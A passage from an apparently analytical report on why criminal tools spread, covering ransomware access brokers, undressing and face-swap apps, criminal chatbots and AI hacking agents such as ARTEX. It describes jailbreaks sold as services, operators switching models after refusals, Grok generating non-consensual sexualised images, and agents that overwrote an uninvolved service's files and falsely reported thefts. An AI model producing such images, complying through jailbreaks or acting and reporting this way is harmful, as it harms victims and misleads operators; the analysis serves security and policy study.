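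Cheaper access saved established gangs little compared with their income. Brokers received at least $14 million in 2025, less than 2 percent of what victims paid in ransoms, and some of that came from other brokers and other kinds of criminals. Even free access would not have made up for the $72 million fall in traced payments. But a newcomer who has not yet received a ransom might attempt an attack when access costs $439 and not when it costs $1,427. SANS, a security training organisation, gives an average price of about $671 for 2025, which fits a gradual decline.

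Chainalysis found that ransom payments tended to rise above their usual level in the 30 days after brokers received unusually large sums. Affiliates have to get into a network before attacking it, so this order makes sense, and it suggests that at least some buyers use the access quickly. It does not show that falling prices caused the rise in attacks, because both could have had the same causes. Darkweb IQ attributes the cheap access to an oversupply of stolen passwords and more automation, some of it with AI, which would also have made it easier for gangs to break in without a broker. Access with full control of a large company's network still sells at a premium.

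The trade has also split into smaller groups. Some analysts tracked as many as 85 active groups in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, "lone wolf" attackers were the largest category in Coveware's cases, at 17 percent, ahead of the best-known gangs. Large programmes remain active, however. Arete (2026), another firm that responds to attacks, linked more than a third of its cases in the first half of the year to three groups. Corsin Camichel, who founded the tracking service eCrime.ch, sees attackers shifting towards small and medium-sized companies, which they expect to pay faster. The numbers of claimed victims and active groups both suggest that participation widened while the average attack was earning less.

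Other attackers have responded to victims' reluctance to pay by spending more on each attack. Coveware's *Insider threats loom while ransom payment rates plummet* (2025) estimates that 99 percent of the market had previously consisted of attacks on whichever companies were easiest to enter. In 2025 many gangs began telephoning companies' help desks and talking the staff into giving them access, a method that two years earlier had been unique to Scattered Spider, a group of native English speakers.

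A group called Silent Ransom went further in 2026. Its members walked into law firms, claimed to be IT staff and copied confidential files from the computers. These attacks are slow and risk arrest, but some law firms paid very large sums to keep their clients' secrets. Mainly because of a few such payments, the average ransom among Coveware's clients rose by 176 percent in the second quarter, to $1.88 million. The median fell by half, to $150,000.

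## Face-swap and undressing apps

Many people who make fake sexual images of others mainly want to humiliate or control them. They use face-swap programs or undressing apps, also called nudifiers, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Fraudsters also use face-swapping, to pose as someone else on a video call or to pass an identity check. Unlike fraudsters, harassers often don't need to deceive anyone, so the two groups may weigh cost and effectiveness differently.

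### From code to a single photograph

People have used AI to make sexual fakes since 2017. The early face-swap programs needed a powerful graphics card, plenty of footage of the target and hours of training. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports that only a small number of skilled people could use them, and that they mostly made fakes of famous women. Their number is hard to estimate. MrDeepFakes, the best-known site for such videos, had over 650,000 users when it closed in May 2025 (*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, 2026), but most of them probably watched videos rather than made them.

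DeepNude, a program released in 2019, could make a fake nude image from a photograph with one click. Its makers soon withdrew it, and SBS The Feed's *‘I felt violated’* reports that they sold the licence to an anonymous buyer for $30,000. Other people reverse-engineered the software and shared copies.

One copy became the basis of a bot, or automated account, on the messaging service Telegram. Sensity's *Automating Image Abuse* (2020) reports that the bot was free and worked on a phone. The operators' computers did the processing, so users no longer needed a graphics card. For 100 roubles, about $1.50, users could skip the queue and remove the watermarks. Sensity's chief executive told The Verge that the main difference was accessibility, because similar code was already free online but only programmers could use it.

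By 2023 dozens of commercial websites offered undressing. They ran diffusion models, a newer type of image generator that anyone could download and adapt. *A Revealing Picture* (Lakatos, 2023) describes sites that offered the first few images free and let customers sign in with an existing social media account. Many customers could start within minutes, without installing or running a model themselves.

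People who did run their own models could download add-ons, small files that adapt an image generator to one person's face. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 add-ons labelled as celebrities on one popular model-sharing site. Making one took as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a high-end graphics card, and using someone else's took even less effort. Half of the 2,804 people who uploaded these add-ons shared only one, and one user shared 975.

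In the winter of 2025–26, users of the social network X could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok, a chatbot built into the site, to change her clothes, and Grok would post the altered picture as a public reply. Undressing websites could already make more explicit images, so the surge that followed did not depend on a new technical ability. Grok made the abuse easier because users didn't have to find a separate tool. It also made the abuse more effective for anyone who wanted to humiliate the woman, because it showed the picture to her and her followers.

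Several organisations provide evidence of adoption, including the Institute for Strategic Dialogue in *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026).

| Period | Tool | Adoption figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | DeepNude | 95,000 downloads | SBS The Feed |
| To July 2020 | Telegram bot | 104,852 women whose altered images users had posted publicly | Rappler, citing Sensity |
| September 2023 | 34 undressing services | Over 24 million website visitors in a month | Lakatos |
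| November 2022 to December 2024 | Celebrity add-ons | 14.9 million downloads | Hawkins and colleagues |
| December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 undressing and face-swap websites | 40.1 million visitors a month | ISD |
| 11 days in winter 2025–26 | Grok | An estimated 3 million sexualised images, 23,000 of them of children | Cui and colleagues, citing an outside report |

These figures count different things (downloads, victims, visitors and images), so they can't be combined into a single growth curve. Some of the add-on downloads had nothing to do with sexual images. The two website figures are the most comparable and suggest that traffic grew by about two thirds. But ISD counted five times as many sites as Lakatos, so part of the increase may come from a wider search. A person who visited several sites may also be counted more than once in either total.

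The targets also changed. Cui and colleagues collected 24,105 fake sexual images and videos from a large anonymous message board over 41 days in early 2026, and 55.8 percent showed people who were not celebrities. Earlier studies had found 4.7 percent. The gap probably exaggerates the change, because earlier researchers had studied MrDeepFakes, which allowed only celebrity targets. In 2020, 63 percent of the Telegram bot's users already said they were targeting people they knew, while 16 percent named celebrities or influencers. Ordinary people seem to have become targets as soon as the tools stopped requiring skill or many pictures.

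### Whether better images came first

The Telegram bot spread in this first wave when it was already easy to use but its images were still poor. The BBC tried the software for *Fake naked photos of thousands of women shared online* and got bad results. The Verge described most of the pictures as obviously fake, with smeared or pixelated flesh, though some could pass for real. Even so, the number of altered images in public channels had nearly tripled in three months, and the channels had about 100,000 members.

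The effects of lower cost and greater effectiveness are harder to separate in the much larger wave of 2023. Lakatos attributes the growth to image models becoming both more capable and more accessible. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* puts more weight on access, arguing that a single photograph and an internet connection were now enough, but users of the free bot in 2020 had needed nothing more. The new websites produced more realistic images, which may explain part of the jump from 100,000 channel members to 24 million monthly visitors.

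Better marketing probably explains another part. About 70 percent of the bot's users came from Russia and other former Soviet countries, whereas the later websites advertised on the world's largest social networks. Lakatos counted 1,280 posts and comments with referral links to these services on Reddit and X in 2022, and more than 32,100 in the first nine months of 2023. Users earned free images when somebody followed their link. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) report in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* that some sites also paid affiliates 25 to 50 percent of the revenue from new customers. The advertising made the tools easier to find, which can matter a lot to casual users, as the closure of the booter market on HackForums had shown.

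Quality and cost changed together again in August 2024 with the release of Flux, an open-weight image model. Flux made better pictures than earlier open models and was cheaper to adapt to a particular face. Uploads of celebrity add-ons jumped that month and reached almost 2,400 in December. Hawkins and colleagues think cheaper adaptation was the main cause, and point out that 80 percent of the add-ons used the efficient method. That statistic shows how people made the add-ons, but they might have made far fewer if the pictures had not also improved.

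The early tools suggest that crude images were good enough for many users once making them took no skill. Later growth is weaker evidence that lower cost predicts spread, because the images were improving at the same time.

### What users paid for

In the second quarter of 2023, a seller on a cybercrime forum offered to make nude images of "any girl" at $1 for one, $8 for ten or $75 for 90. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) suggest in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* that such prices could help measure how well guardrails work. If popular AI models had made these images on request, few people would have paid a stranger for them.

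Commercial sites later charged less. Gibson and colleagues examined 20 of them in July 2024 and found that the 19 automated sites charged an average of 31 cents an image on their cheapest paid plans, with a range from 6 cents to $1. By early 2026, ISD found typical prices of 10 to 50 cents, usually after one to five free images. Some of the apparent fall since 2023 comes from comparing single purchases with subscriptions. *My body is not your Porn* (2026) reports a higher price in South Korea, about 2,000 won (roughly $1.50) an image. It also describes a Telegram room there with over 220,000 participants, where a bot made an image in five to seven seconds.

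The fall in price came too late to explain mass adoption. Undressing sites already had 24 million visitors in September 2023, when Lakatos found that a single image credit could cost $1.99. Someone who wants to humiliate one classmate would save less than $2 with the cheaper plans. The earlier drop in required skill saved that person weeks of learning and the price of a graphics card.

Most visitors probably pay nothing. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* cites an estimate of over $36 million for the undressing-app economy. If that is a year's revenue, and if the sites earning it attract about as many people as ISD's 181 sites, that averages 7 or 8 cents per visitor per month.

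Seven of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues examined charged extra for higher-quality images, and seven charged to remove watermarks. Slightly more charged for convenience. Eight sold faster processing, and ten sold a better place in the queue. An image cost 34 cents on average on sites where more expensive plans unlocked more features, and 30 cents on sites where every plan had roughly the same features. Only one site offered work by a human editor, at $20 an image, about 65 times the average automated price. The researchers recorded what the sites advertised, so the study does not show how many customers bought each option.

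Free downloads also seem to have been far more popular than paid commissions. The add-ons that Hawkins and colleagues studied had 14.9 million downloads. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) counts 321 deepfake requests on the same site's commission board, 289 of them for images of women. The studies cover different periods, and most of the requests were not openly sexual.

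The prevalence of fake videos suggests that effectiveness predicts spread better than cost does. In one comparison by Cui and colleagues, a short clip costs about 17 times as much to generate as a still image, yet videos made up 34 percent of the fakes they collected. Volunteers on the message board made them for other users, often in return for praise. People clearly wanted video, although those who asked for it didn't have to pay the extra cost.

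### What laws and platform limits did

The clearest fall in use followed the limits on Grok. From 9 January 2026, after a public outcry, only paying users could edit images, and on 14 January new safeguards against undressing took effect. ISD counted more than 428,000 posts between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 in which users asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance. Most dated from roughly the two weeks before 11 January. The number fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, by which time Grok appeared to be refusing such requests.

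The payment rule raised the cost of using Grok, while the safeguards made an attempt much less likely to succeed. The two changes came only five days apart, so the monthly totals cannot show which mattered more. Requests would probably have fallen somewhat without any new limits, because press coverage had peaked in early January and some people may have been copying what they saw in the news. Some of the people Grok refused may have moved to undressing websites, which spammers were advertising on X at the time.

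Laws and other platform rules had less visible effects. Britain bans sharing intimate images without consent and, since July 2025, has required sites with pornographic content to check users' ages. ISD found that 163 of the 181 sites it examined were still accessible from Britain in April 2026, and only two of those verified age. The ten busiest sites received 3.1 million visits from Britain between December and February. People were therefore still using the sites, but without an earlier count it is unclear whether the law reduced use.

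App stores did make the tools harder to find. ISD found undressing apps in Apple's and Google's stores in March 2026 but not in June. This probably had little effect on the websites, since people reached the ten busiest directly in more than half of visits and through search engines in another quarter. Advertising rules were easier to evade. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had promised to act against such apps, but ISD found over 600 identical adverts aimed at British users between April and July 2025.

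MrDeepFakes closed because a company stopped providing it with an essential service. The closure removed a large library of videos and a meeting place for their makers, but people could still generate new images elsewhere. Indicator judged that doing so was "as easy as ever", and found that the main address of one well-known undressing site received 1.98 million visits in October 2025. Graphika's *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, based on monitoring from August 2025 to March 2026, calls the services "tenacious and adaptive" in the face of regulation and moderation.

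Cutting off payments would probably hurt these sites less than it hurt the spam trade. Seventeen of the 20 sites in Gibson and colleagues' sample accepted cryptocurrency, and five accepted nothing else. ISD found that some sites displayed an ordinary card payment page but converted the money to cryptocurrency. Even if every paid site closed, people with the necessary skill could still run the free models on their own computers.

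Undressing sites depend on a few large technology companies for convenience. An audit of 85 sites, cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, found that 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare to deliver their pages and 53 let customers sign in through Google. Operators could replace these services, but slower pages and longer registration might put off casual users, as small obstacles did for users of booters.

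### Why fraudsters need better fakes

A harasser can succeed even if nobody believes the image is real. ISD's researchers read requests from people who wanted to humiliate a woman in public, and many posted the requests where she would see them. One person wanted to send a fake nude to a woman's group chat because it would be "really really funny". Such a harasser needs a recognisable face and an audience. A crude image already gives a high chance of success (*p* in the attacker's sum), so extra realism adds little.

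Realism matters more to a harasser who wants other people to act on the image. Another user in ISD's sample asked for pictures of a teacher in order to threaten her job. An employer might ignore an obvious fake but suspend her over a convincing one.

A fraudster who uses live face-swapping can lose the whole payment if the fake looks wrong. Suppose a romance scammer has spent weeks writing to someone who will send $5,000 if a video call goes well. If a crude face-swap convinces one victim in five, the call is worth $1,000 on average. A better one that convinces three in five makes the call worth $3,000, so the scammer should be willing to pay up to $2,000 more per call for it. Most harassers would have no reason to pay that much, because they make no money from their targets. Fraudsters trying to pass an automated identity check have a similar incentive to buy the better tool, since a face-swap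 that fails the check earns nothing.

There is much less evidence on how fraudsters use deepfakes than on sexual images. Hughes and colleagues, who studied cybercrime forums from late 2022 to December 2025, found that talk of deepfakes in commercial fraud was mostly speculation or a response to news stories. They suspect that only more professional groups, which do not discuss their methods on open forums, make serious use of them. Forum members did report using fake images and video to verify accounts, and some used them in romance scams.

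One member's account from early 2025 fits the example well. The member sold sexual content under a false identity, starting with basic deepfakes and spending the income on a computer and later on software. Anyone who wrote received a message in a cloned voice. People who wanted more proof could get a photograph showing the supposed model's name, and the seller made video calls with a live face-swap only "in very specific cases". The seller used earlier income to improve quality and saved the most demanding method for customers who would not pay without it. But this is one unverified post, and it doesn't give the price of the software or the success rate of the calls.

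Judging by other posts, cheap fakes lose some of their value as they spread. Forum members complained that potential victims had become more suspicious of automated replies, and some advised using a real person and charging more. In late 2023 one member predicted that if 5,000 people on the forum tried to copy a successful AI-generated influencer, 4,995 would fail, because success depended on advertising and followers as well as pictures. A free image generator would not supply the advertising or the followers.

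People who expect to earn money from fake images also seem more willing to pay for custom work. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identifies 593 listings for AI-made sexual content on a freelance marketplace, some from sellers who offered to train custom models. About 75 percent of the sellers had joined in 2025. More than half aimed their services at OnlyFans, a site where creators charge subscribers. Some customers may run legal accounts for invented characters, so the listings are evidence of demand from people seeking an income, but not specifically from fraudsters.

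Face-swapping may be getting easier for less skilled fraudsters to access. *AI-as-a-service* (Sandle, 2026) reports that criminals are increasingly sharing deepfake tools and prompts to expand existing kinds of fraud, and are developing less of their own AI. This would lower the upfront cost for newcomers, but they would still need a face-swap good enough to last through a video call.

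## Chatbots and coding agents in cybercrime

The early undressing apps spread despite their poor pictures because many harassers needed only a recognisable face. Sellers of criminal chatbots also promised to save people time and reduce the skill they needed, but the chatbots found few lasting users. From 2023, sellers on hacking forums advertised programs that worked like ChatGPT and would answer any question about fraud or malware. WormGPT was the best known, and others included FraudGPT and DarkGPT.

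Most of these products seem to have been ordinary AI models with a new name. Lin and colleagues (2023, summarised by Hughes and colleagues) examined 212 such services and found that they ran on only eight underlying models. Customers were mainly paying for a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's guardrails (the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests). The services worked to some extent, since Lin's team used them to produce phishing emails, fake websites and basic exploits.

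Free alternatives worked about as well as criminal chatbots. When one much-publicised chatbot closed, people who said they were its developers admitted that it was only an unrestricted chatbot built on GPT-J 6B, a small model that anyone could download, and that a well-known jailbreak would get the same or better results from ChatGPT. Many exploit kits were also copies of one another, but they saved their buyers most of the technical work. Forum members complained that criminal chatbots could not produce usable code without a lot of help from an expert, so beginners still faced the hardest part of the work.

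Buyers also had trouble telling which products were genuine. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) counts 27 criminal AI products in 50 forum discussions, and 21 of the products came up only once or twice. Some appeared unfinished or vanished within months. Forum members warned each other about scams, police traps and hidden code that would send stolen data to the seller.

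A low price does little to solve this problem. If each product costs $50 and one in five works, a buyer will spend $250 on average to find a good one and will waste time on four bad ones. Halving the price or doubling the share of products that work would each save $125, but doubling the share would also cut the average number of bad purchases from four to one and a half.

Many people on the forums asked for free access, so even a modest price may have deterred some. But Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners who got access had learned to hack or built working tools with it.

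### What forum members used AI for

The most detailed evidence up to 2025 comes from CrimeBB, a database of more than 100 million posts from hacking forums and chat channels. Hughes and colleagues searched it for AI terms and kept the 97,895 discussions that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. They used software to group the discussions by topic and track each topic over time.

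They also read 3,203 of the discussions closely. They chose 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics. An AI model picked the other 2,603 as relevant to AI-assisted coding. The model's selection alone would have been misleading, because it consisted mostly of long conversations about coding, while the other samples showed that criminals more often used AI for other things.

Members used AI mainly in schemes that earn very little per attempt. Some filled websites with AI-written articles to attract visitors and advertising money. Their income per page had been falling, partly because Google had begun to answer searches with AI summaries, so they produced more pages. Others sold AI-written e-books, ran social media bots or used chatbots in romance scams. Some of these businesses brought in only a few hundred dollars a week, and most still required a lot of editing and supervision.

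These schemes resemble spam, in which very cheap attempts made up for a tiny success rate. They were already heavily automated before chatbots arrived, so AI made an existing business somewhat cheaper to run.

AI made less difference to hacking. Beginners could already get ready-made scripts, often for free, so they had little reason to ask a chatbot to write new ones. Experienced programmers saved some time on routine code but had to check it for mistakes. The study found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new software flaw. It also found no market for AI agents (programs in which a model carries out steps on its own) that run botnets or booters.

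This absence of discussion is hard to interpret because discussion is a poor measure of use. People may stop discussing a tool because they have moved on from it or because they have learned to use it well. Talk of criminal chatbots declined after early 2024, and discussions of how to jailbreak mainstream models largely replaced it. Talk of AI-written articles also declined, but the researchers suggest that this was because the methods had matured and members no longer needed advice.

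Hughes and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only forums anyone could join, so their data leave out invitation-only groups and people who communicate privately. Some communities may have moved to services such as Discord and Telegram. The researchers advise policymakers not to panic, but say a major innovation could still change the situation in 2026.

Dupont and colleagues had access to some of the more exclusive forums. They studied 163 discussions from January to July 2025, involving 1,661 people on 21 forums. They judged that nearly a third of the discussions showed a high level of technical skill, but concluded that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity".

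The analysis relies on the sociologist Everett Rogers's theory of how innovations spread, in which people hear about an innovation, form an opinion, decide whether to adopt it, put it to use and then confirm or reverse their decision. They adopt it faster if it has a clear advantage, fits their existing habits, is simple, can be tried cheaply and produces results that others can see. Criminal chatbots were simple to use, but their advantage over free tools was unclear, and successful criminals had good reason to hide their results. Potential users therefore had little evidence that the chatbots worked, so the theory helps explain why an easy, fairly cheap product might fail.

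The sample also has weaknesses. A search tool from Flare, a company that sells intelligence about criminal forums, returned 12,707 discussions, and the researchers kept about one in 80. Some participants may have been undercover security analysts. One of the three researchers works for Flare, but such a company would normally gain more from alarming findings than sceptical ones.

### Guardrails as a cost

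Forum members could often get around guardrails, but doing so took time. By late 2024 they found the leading chatbots harder to jailbreak, and a new method usually worked for a week at most. Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails made AI crime harder, though not impossible.

The work of jailbreaking a chatbot burdens occasional users most. If it takes four hours to find a jailbreak that lasts a week, someone who wants a single phishing email could write it by hand in less time. A spammer who generates 10,000 messages that week spends less than two seconds per message on the jailbreak, but an automated business stops whenever the jailbreak fails. Guardrails may therefore have discouraged large-scale use mainly by making it unreliable.

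Members also looked for models that refused less often. Dupont and colleagues report that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appealed mainly for their fewer restrictions and greater privacy, and less for their low cost. But several members considered models running on a home computer far too weak for serious work, and one said they had less than 1 percent of the power of commercial models. ChatGPT came up in 32 of the 61 discussions about legal AI products, and the Chinese model DeepSeek in 17.

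Some criminals preferred to get commercial models at a discount. One seller offered Google accounts with a $250-a-month AI subscription for $80 each. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in such accounts, and complaints about usage limits. The trade suggests that price mattered to people who wanted AI, and that they wanted good models more than models made for crime.

A refusal does little to hinder a criminal who can switch to a model that will comply and is nearly as good. If every model that will comply is much worse, the criminal must either find a jailbreak or accept poor results. Guardrails on the leading models can therefore lose much of their effect as less restricted models improve, even if the guardrails get no weaker.

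### Phishing and scam calls

Phishing was one of the few uses that even sceptical forum members thought practical. It needs persuasive writing, which chatbots do well, and a mistake in one email matters little. In the spear-phishing experiment described earlier, AI made each email much cheaper to write but no more persuasive.

That result came from a purpose-built system in a research setting, so it shows how much criminals could save but not how many were doing so. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* offers some evidence that criminals were interested. Members had more ideas for using AI in fraud than in malware. They discussed software that varies the wording of each email to get past spam filters, which would raise effectiveness, and chatbots that let scammers practise on a simulated victim.

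Others were working on automated phone calls. One seller advertised a system that would call victims in different languages, sound human and ask for the one-time codes banks use to confirm logins. Another member was developing a similar system and planned to release it for free. If such systems work, they could reduce the work involved in the long conversations that made advance-fee scammers want to discourage doubtful victims. But the claims come from the software's developers, and a buyer on one forum complained about an "insane" price for a related tool.

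Scammers who use AI seem to earn more, according to early findings by Chainalysis. Dupont and colleagues caution that this may reflect a small group of early adopters. More capable scammers may also be more likely to adopt AI, in which case their skill would explain part of their higher income.

### Agents that carry out attacks

The first well-documented attacks by AI agents involved spies. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its models to automate much of a hacking campaign. According to Hughes and colleagues, the group mainly used AI to coordinate ordinary, freely available hacking tools on a larger scale. The AI also made up some of its results, which made the campaign less effective.

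By October 2026 ordinary criminals were using agents too. Many used ARTEX, a Chinese program whose agents work together to examine a website, try to break in and check the results. Its developer built it for companies to test their own security and made the code public. After criminals used it against South Korean banks, the developer withdrew the code on 8 October. Copies and a paid edition remained in use, according to an FBI alert described in YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). One copy contained a backdoor, the kind of trap forum members had worried about a year earlier.

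Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counts 2,557 systems that had hosted the program, 1,608 of which were still accessible. Several of these systems may have belonged to one person, and legitimate security testers may have been using some of them. Check Point sells firewalls, email security and protection against AI agents, so it gains when customers worry about such attacks.

The operators of ten servers accidentally left their databases open, which gave Check Point's researchers a rare record of what attacks cost and earned. *36 миллиардов токенов и три полезных сертификата. Хакеры узнали настоящую цену ИИ* (Antipov, 2026) describes three of the campaigns. The costs cover only tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for when people use their models.

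| What the attacker wanted | Targets | Length | Cost of AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates for signing iPhone apps | 10 services | About two weeks | $700–$1,500 | More than 300 stolen, 3 usable |
| Game accounts | 13 websites | Five days | $180–$360 | About 6,000 working accounts |
| Cryptocurrency | 292 targets | Four days | Not given | Nothing |

Each usable certificate cost between $233 and $500, and each working game account cost 3 to 6 cents. Neither figure includes servers or the operator's time. The sale prices of the certificates and accounts are also unclear, so the campaigns may or may not have been profitable.

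The cryptocurrency campaign failed, but it was cheap. Its agents used 167.5 million tokens, which would have cost $3 to $7 at the roughly 2 to 4 cents per million that the certificate campaign paid. The attacker's wallet stayed empty, although some agents reported that they had stolen money because they mistook a website's response for a completed payment.

These attacks needed very little human work. *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that agents in the cryptocurrency campaign produced over 400,000 messages without any instructions after the initial set-up. In most of the campaigns, operators did little more than ask for updates. While looking for a way into a wallet holding about $600,000, agents also got into a service that distributes iPhone apps and overwrote some of its files. The owners restored the original files, and there was no sign of theft.

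The most common models were from DeepSeek's low-cost Flash family. The researchers saw guardrails interfere only when an operator used Anthropic's Opus 5.5. After it refused, the operator switched to Chinese models. The refusals denied the operator a stronger model, which may have reduced the campaign's chance of success, but they did not end the campaign.

Ten exposed databases are a small sample, and attackers who leave a database open may be less skilled than others, so more careful operators could have had better results. The security company CrowdStrike found that a group linked to China had also used ARTEX and DeepSeek, against more than 200 organisations. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) lists extensive intrusions at two Latin American foreign ministries. CrowdStrike sells protection against such groups, and its report cites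 no confirmation from a government or a victim.

### The surge of October 2026

Security companies reported an unusually large number of break-ins that month. Reuters surveyed 16 firms that respond to attacks, insure against them or sell related technology, and Claims Journal published the results in *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Most of the firms make money from the problem they described, and they counted different things.

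| Firm | What it counted | Change in October |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Calls from regular customers for response teams | Fivefold increase |
| Sygnia | Attacks | Three times October 2025 |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than double the 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | Up 72% on October 2025 |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Incidents or critical cases | Up by about two thirds |
| LevelBlue | Incidents | Up 60% on October 2025 |
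| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41% on October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Up 27% on October 2025 |
| Sophos, Huntress | Incidents | No change on October 2025 |

The middle of this range is an increase of about two thirds. Requests for help may exaggerate the rise, because a victim whom one firm turns away will call another and be counted twice. Counts of completed cases may understate it, because a full firm cannot take on more. Sygnia rejected as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June.

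AI probably contributed to the surge, but the figures do not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not. Other evidence comes from individual cases. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the British prime minister blamed AI for an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and that Canada's government also reported AI attacks on its systems. Rapid7 described a climb that had lasted all year, which fits a gradual spread of AI tools better than a sudden change in October.

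Rapid7 also found that minor intrusions were rising sharply while the number of severe incidents stayed level. Cheaper attacks would produce this pattern, because people would make many more attempts on easy targets without becoming better at breaking into well-defended ones. But the security industry attributed several major breaches to AI tools, including a $6 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October. If that attribution is right, AI was helping some attackers do very serious damage.

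Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, described an American company that agreed to pay a ransomware gang, which replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." This is a single story from a company that sells help to victims, and the gang may have had another reason to stall. If the story is true and the gang had more victims than it could handle, its bottleneck had moved from breaking into companies to collecting the money. Cheaper break-ins would then bring in no more income until the gang could negotiate faster. Members of the forums that Dupont and colleagues studied were already discussing agents that could negotiate with victims unsupervised.

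### Price or capability

Greater capability, and not only a fall in price, explains the change between 2025 and 2026. Criminals in 2025 could already use free chatbots, download open-weight models or buy discounted accounts, yet few of them found AI useful for hacking. By late 2026 the models could carry out a long series of steps with little supervision, which made cheap access more useful to criminals.

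But for the criminals who used ARTEX, the main benefit was lower cost. The agents stole certificates by trying weak passwords and exploiting flaws in websites, which skilled people could already do. Only about 1 percent of the certificates were usable, and about 3.3 percent of the game logins worked. The attacks were still worth trying because the agents did two weeks of work for at most $1,500. Replacing the attacker's labour counts as a cut in cost under the rule used for ready-made packaging, even though it required a more capable model.

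The low price of tokens also mattered, because agents use so many. The certificate campaign used 36 billion. If tokens had been ten times the price, each usable certificate would have cost $2,300 to $5,000 and each game account 30 to 60 cents. Attackers might still have paid that for a valuable target, but they would have had less reason to try hundreds of uncertain ones.

Both price and capability therefore seem to have contributed, with capability improving first. The spies in Anthropic's report were running agents in 2025, when most forum members still saw AI as a way to save time on routine code. Widespread criminal use became visible after agents came in a free package and could run on cheap models that rarely refused. The Office exploit spread in a similar order in 2017, with spies using it for months before free builders brought in many other criminals.

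The order is less certain than it was for the Office exploit, because the 2025 evidence comes from two studies of what people said, mostly on open forums, while the 2026 evidence comes from exposed servers and security companies' case files. Skilled groups may have been using agents privately in 2025 without appearing in either study. It is also possible that most forum members still relied on ready-made scripts in October 2026, and that a much smaller number of people running agents caused most of the increase in attacks.

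## What the cases share and where they differ

In all six cases, a tool spread from people who could build it to people who could not. The table scores each case by the rule given at the start, which counts ready-made packaging as a cut in cost. The "Came first" column lists the earliest large change before mass adoption.

| Tool | Price | Skill or time | Success or yield | Came first | Measure of adoption | Confidence |
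|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Fell from at least $250,000 per million letters to under $80 per million emails | Fell with mailing programs, then rented botnets | Far below postal advertising, and falling | Cost | Messages sent | High for volume, low for number of spammers |
| Browser exploit kits | Rose for some leading kits, later fell for others | Fell sharply from 2006 | No better than the same exploits in skilled hands | Cost | Share of malicious sites, paying customers | Moderate |
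| DDoS-for-hire | About $10–$20 a month, with no earlier record | Fell to a few clicks | Stronger attacks from 2017, after thousands had joined | Cost | Attacks, registered accounts | Low for the order, moderate for the effect of effort and risk |
| Ransomware | Free kits from 2015 | Fell from 2015, and again with access brokers | Rose in 2013 and again from about 2019 | Effectiveness | Payments, incidents | Moderate for money, low for number of attackers |
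| Face-swap and undressing apps | Free by 2020 | Fell from weeks to one click in 2019 | Poor images at first, better by 2023 | Cost | Channel members, website visitors | Moderate for 2020, low for 2023 |
| AI chatbots and agents | Free software and cheap tokens by 2026 | Agents did two weeks' work for at most $1,500 | Low, with no earlier rate to compare | Cost, after models improved | Systems hosting ARTEX, reported break-ins | Low |

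Lower cost came first in five of the six cases. The verdict on AI is the most debatable, because the models became more capable before criminals began using agents widely. But most of what the ARTEX agents stole was useless, and better models mainly saved criminals labour, which counts as a cost under the rule.

Price alone explains much less. It clearly fell before mass adoption in only two cases, spam and the free Telegram bot that digitally undressed people in photographs. Some leading exploit kits became more expensive as the trade grew, and booter prices seem to have changed little. In most of the cases, attackers came to need less skill or time instead.

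The score also depends heavily on how packaging is classified. If packaging counts as effectiveness, cost leads in one case instead of five. Exploit kits, booters and AI agents move from cost to effectiveness. Undressing apps become a draw, since DeepNude's one-click design would count as effectiveness but the Telegram bot's free processing would still count as lower cost. Spam remains a cost case because its users saved on paper and postage, and ransomware remains an effectiveness case.

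Packaging can reasonably be counted as part of cost, because the seller does work that the buyer would otherwise have to do. Hughes and colleagues describe how early criminal tools were so hard to use that a second trade developed to help customers set them up. Sellers then found it more profitable to offer the tool and the help together as a service. *Plug and Prey?*, a study of anonymous online markets, likewise describes outsourcing as lowering the barriers to entry for aspiring criminals. Even so, "cost came first" is mostly a claim about skill, and reading it as a claim about price would be misleading.

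Some of the evidence supports cost however packaging is counted. The HackForums ban and the British police adverts held back attacks even though booters remained just as easy to operate, so the effort of finding a service and the fear of arrest mattered separately from packaging.

### Where the simple explanations fail

Lower cost alone was not enough to make these tools spread widely. Tox made ransomware free in 2015, but payments rose steeply only around 2020, once gangs were demanding larger ransoms and stealing data. Criminal chatbots were cheap and simple but kept few users. The use of browser exploit kits collapsed in 2016 even though kit prices on the Russian market had been falling.

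Effectiveness alone is no better at predicting spread. Spam drew far fewer responses than postal advertising and still became most of the world's email. The Telegram bot spread while most of its pictures were obvious fakes. Blackhole had far more customers than Cool, Paunch's more effective kit. In the third quarter of 2026, ordinary DDoS attacks multiplied while the most powerful ones became rarer.

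### Good enough, then cheap

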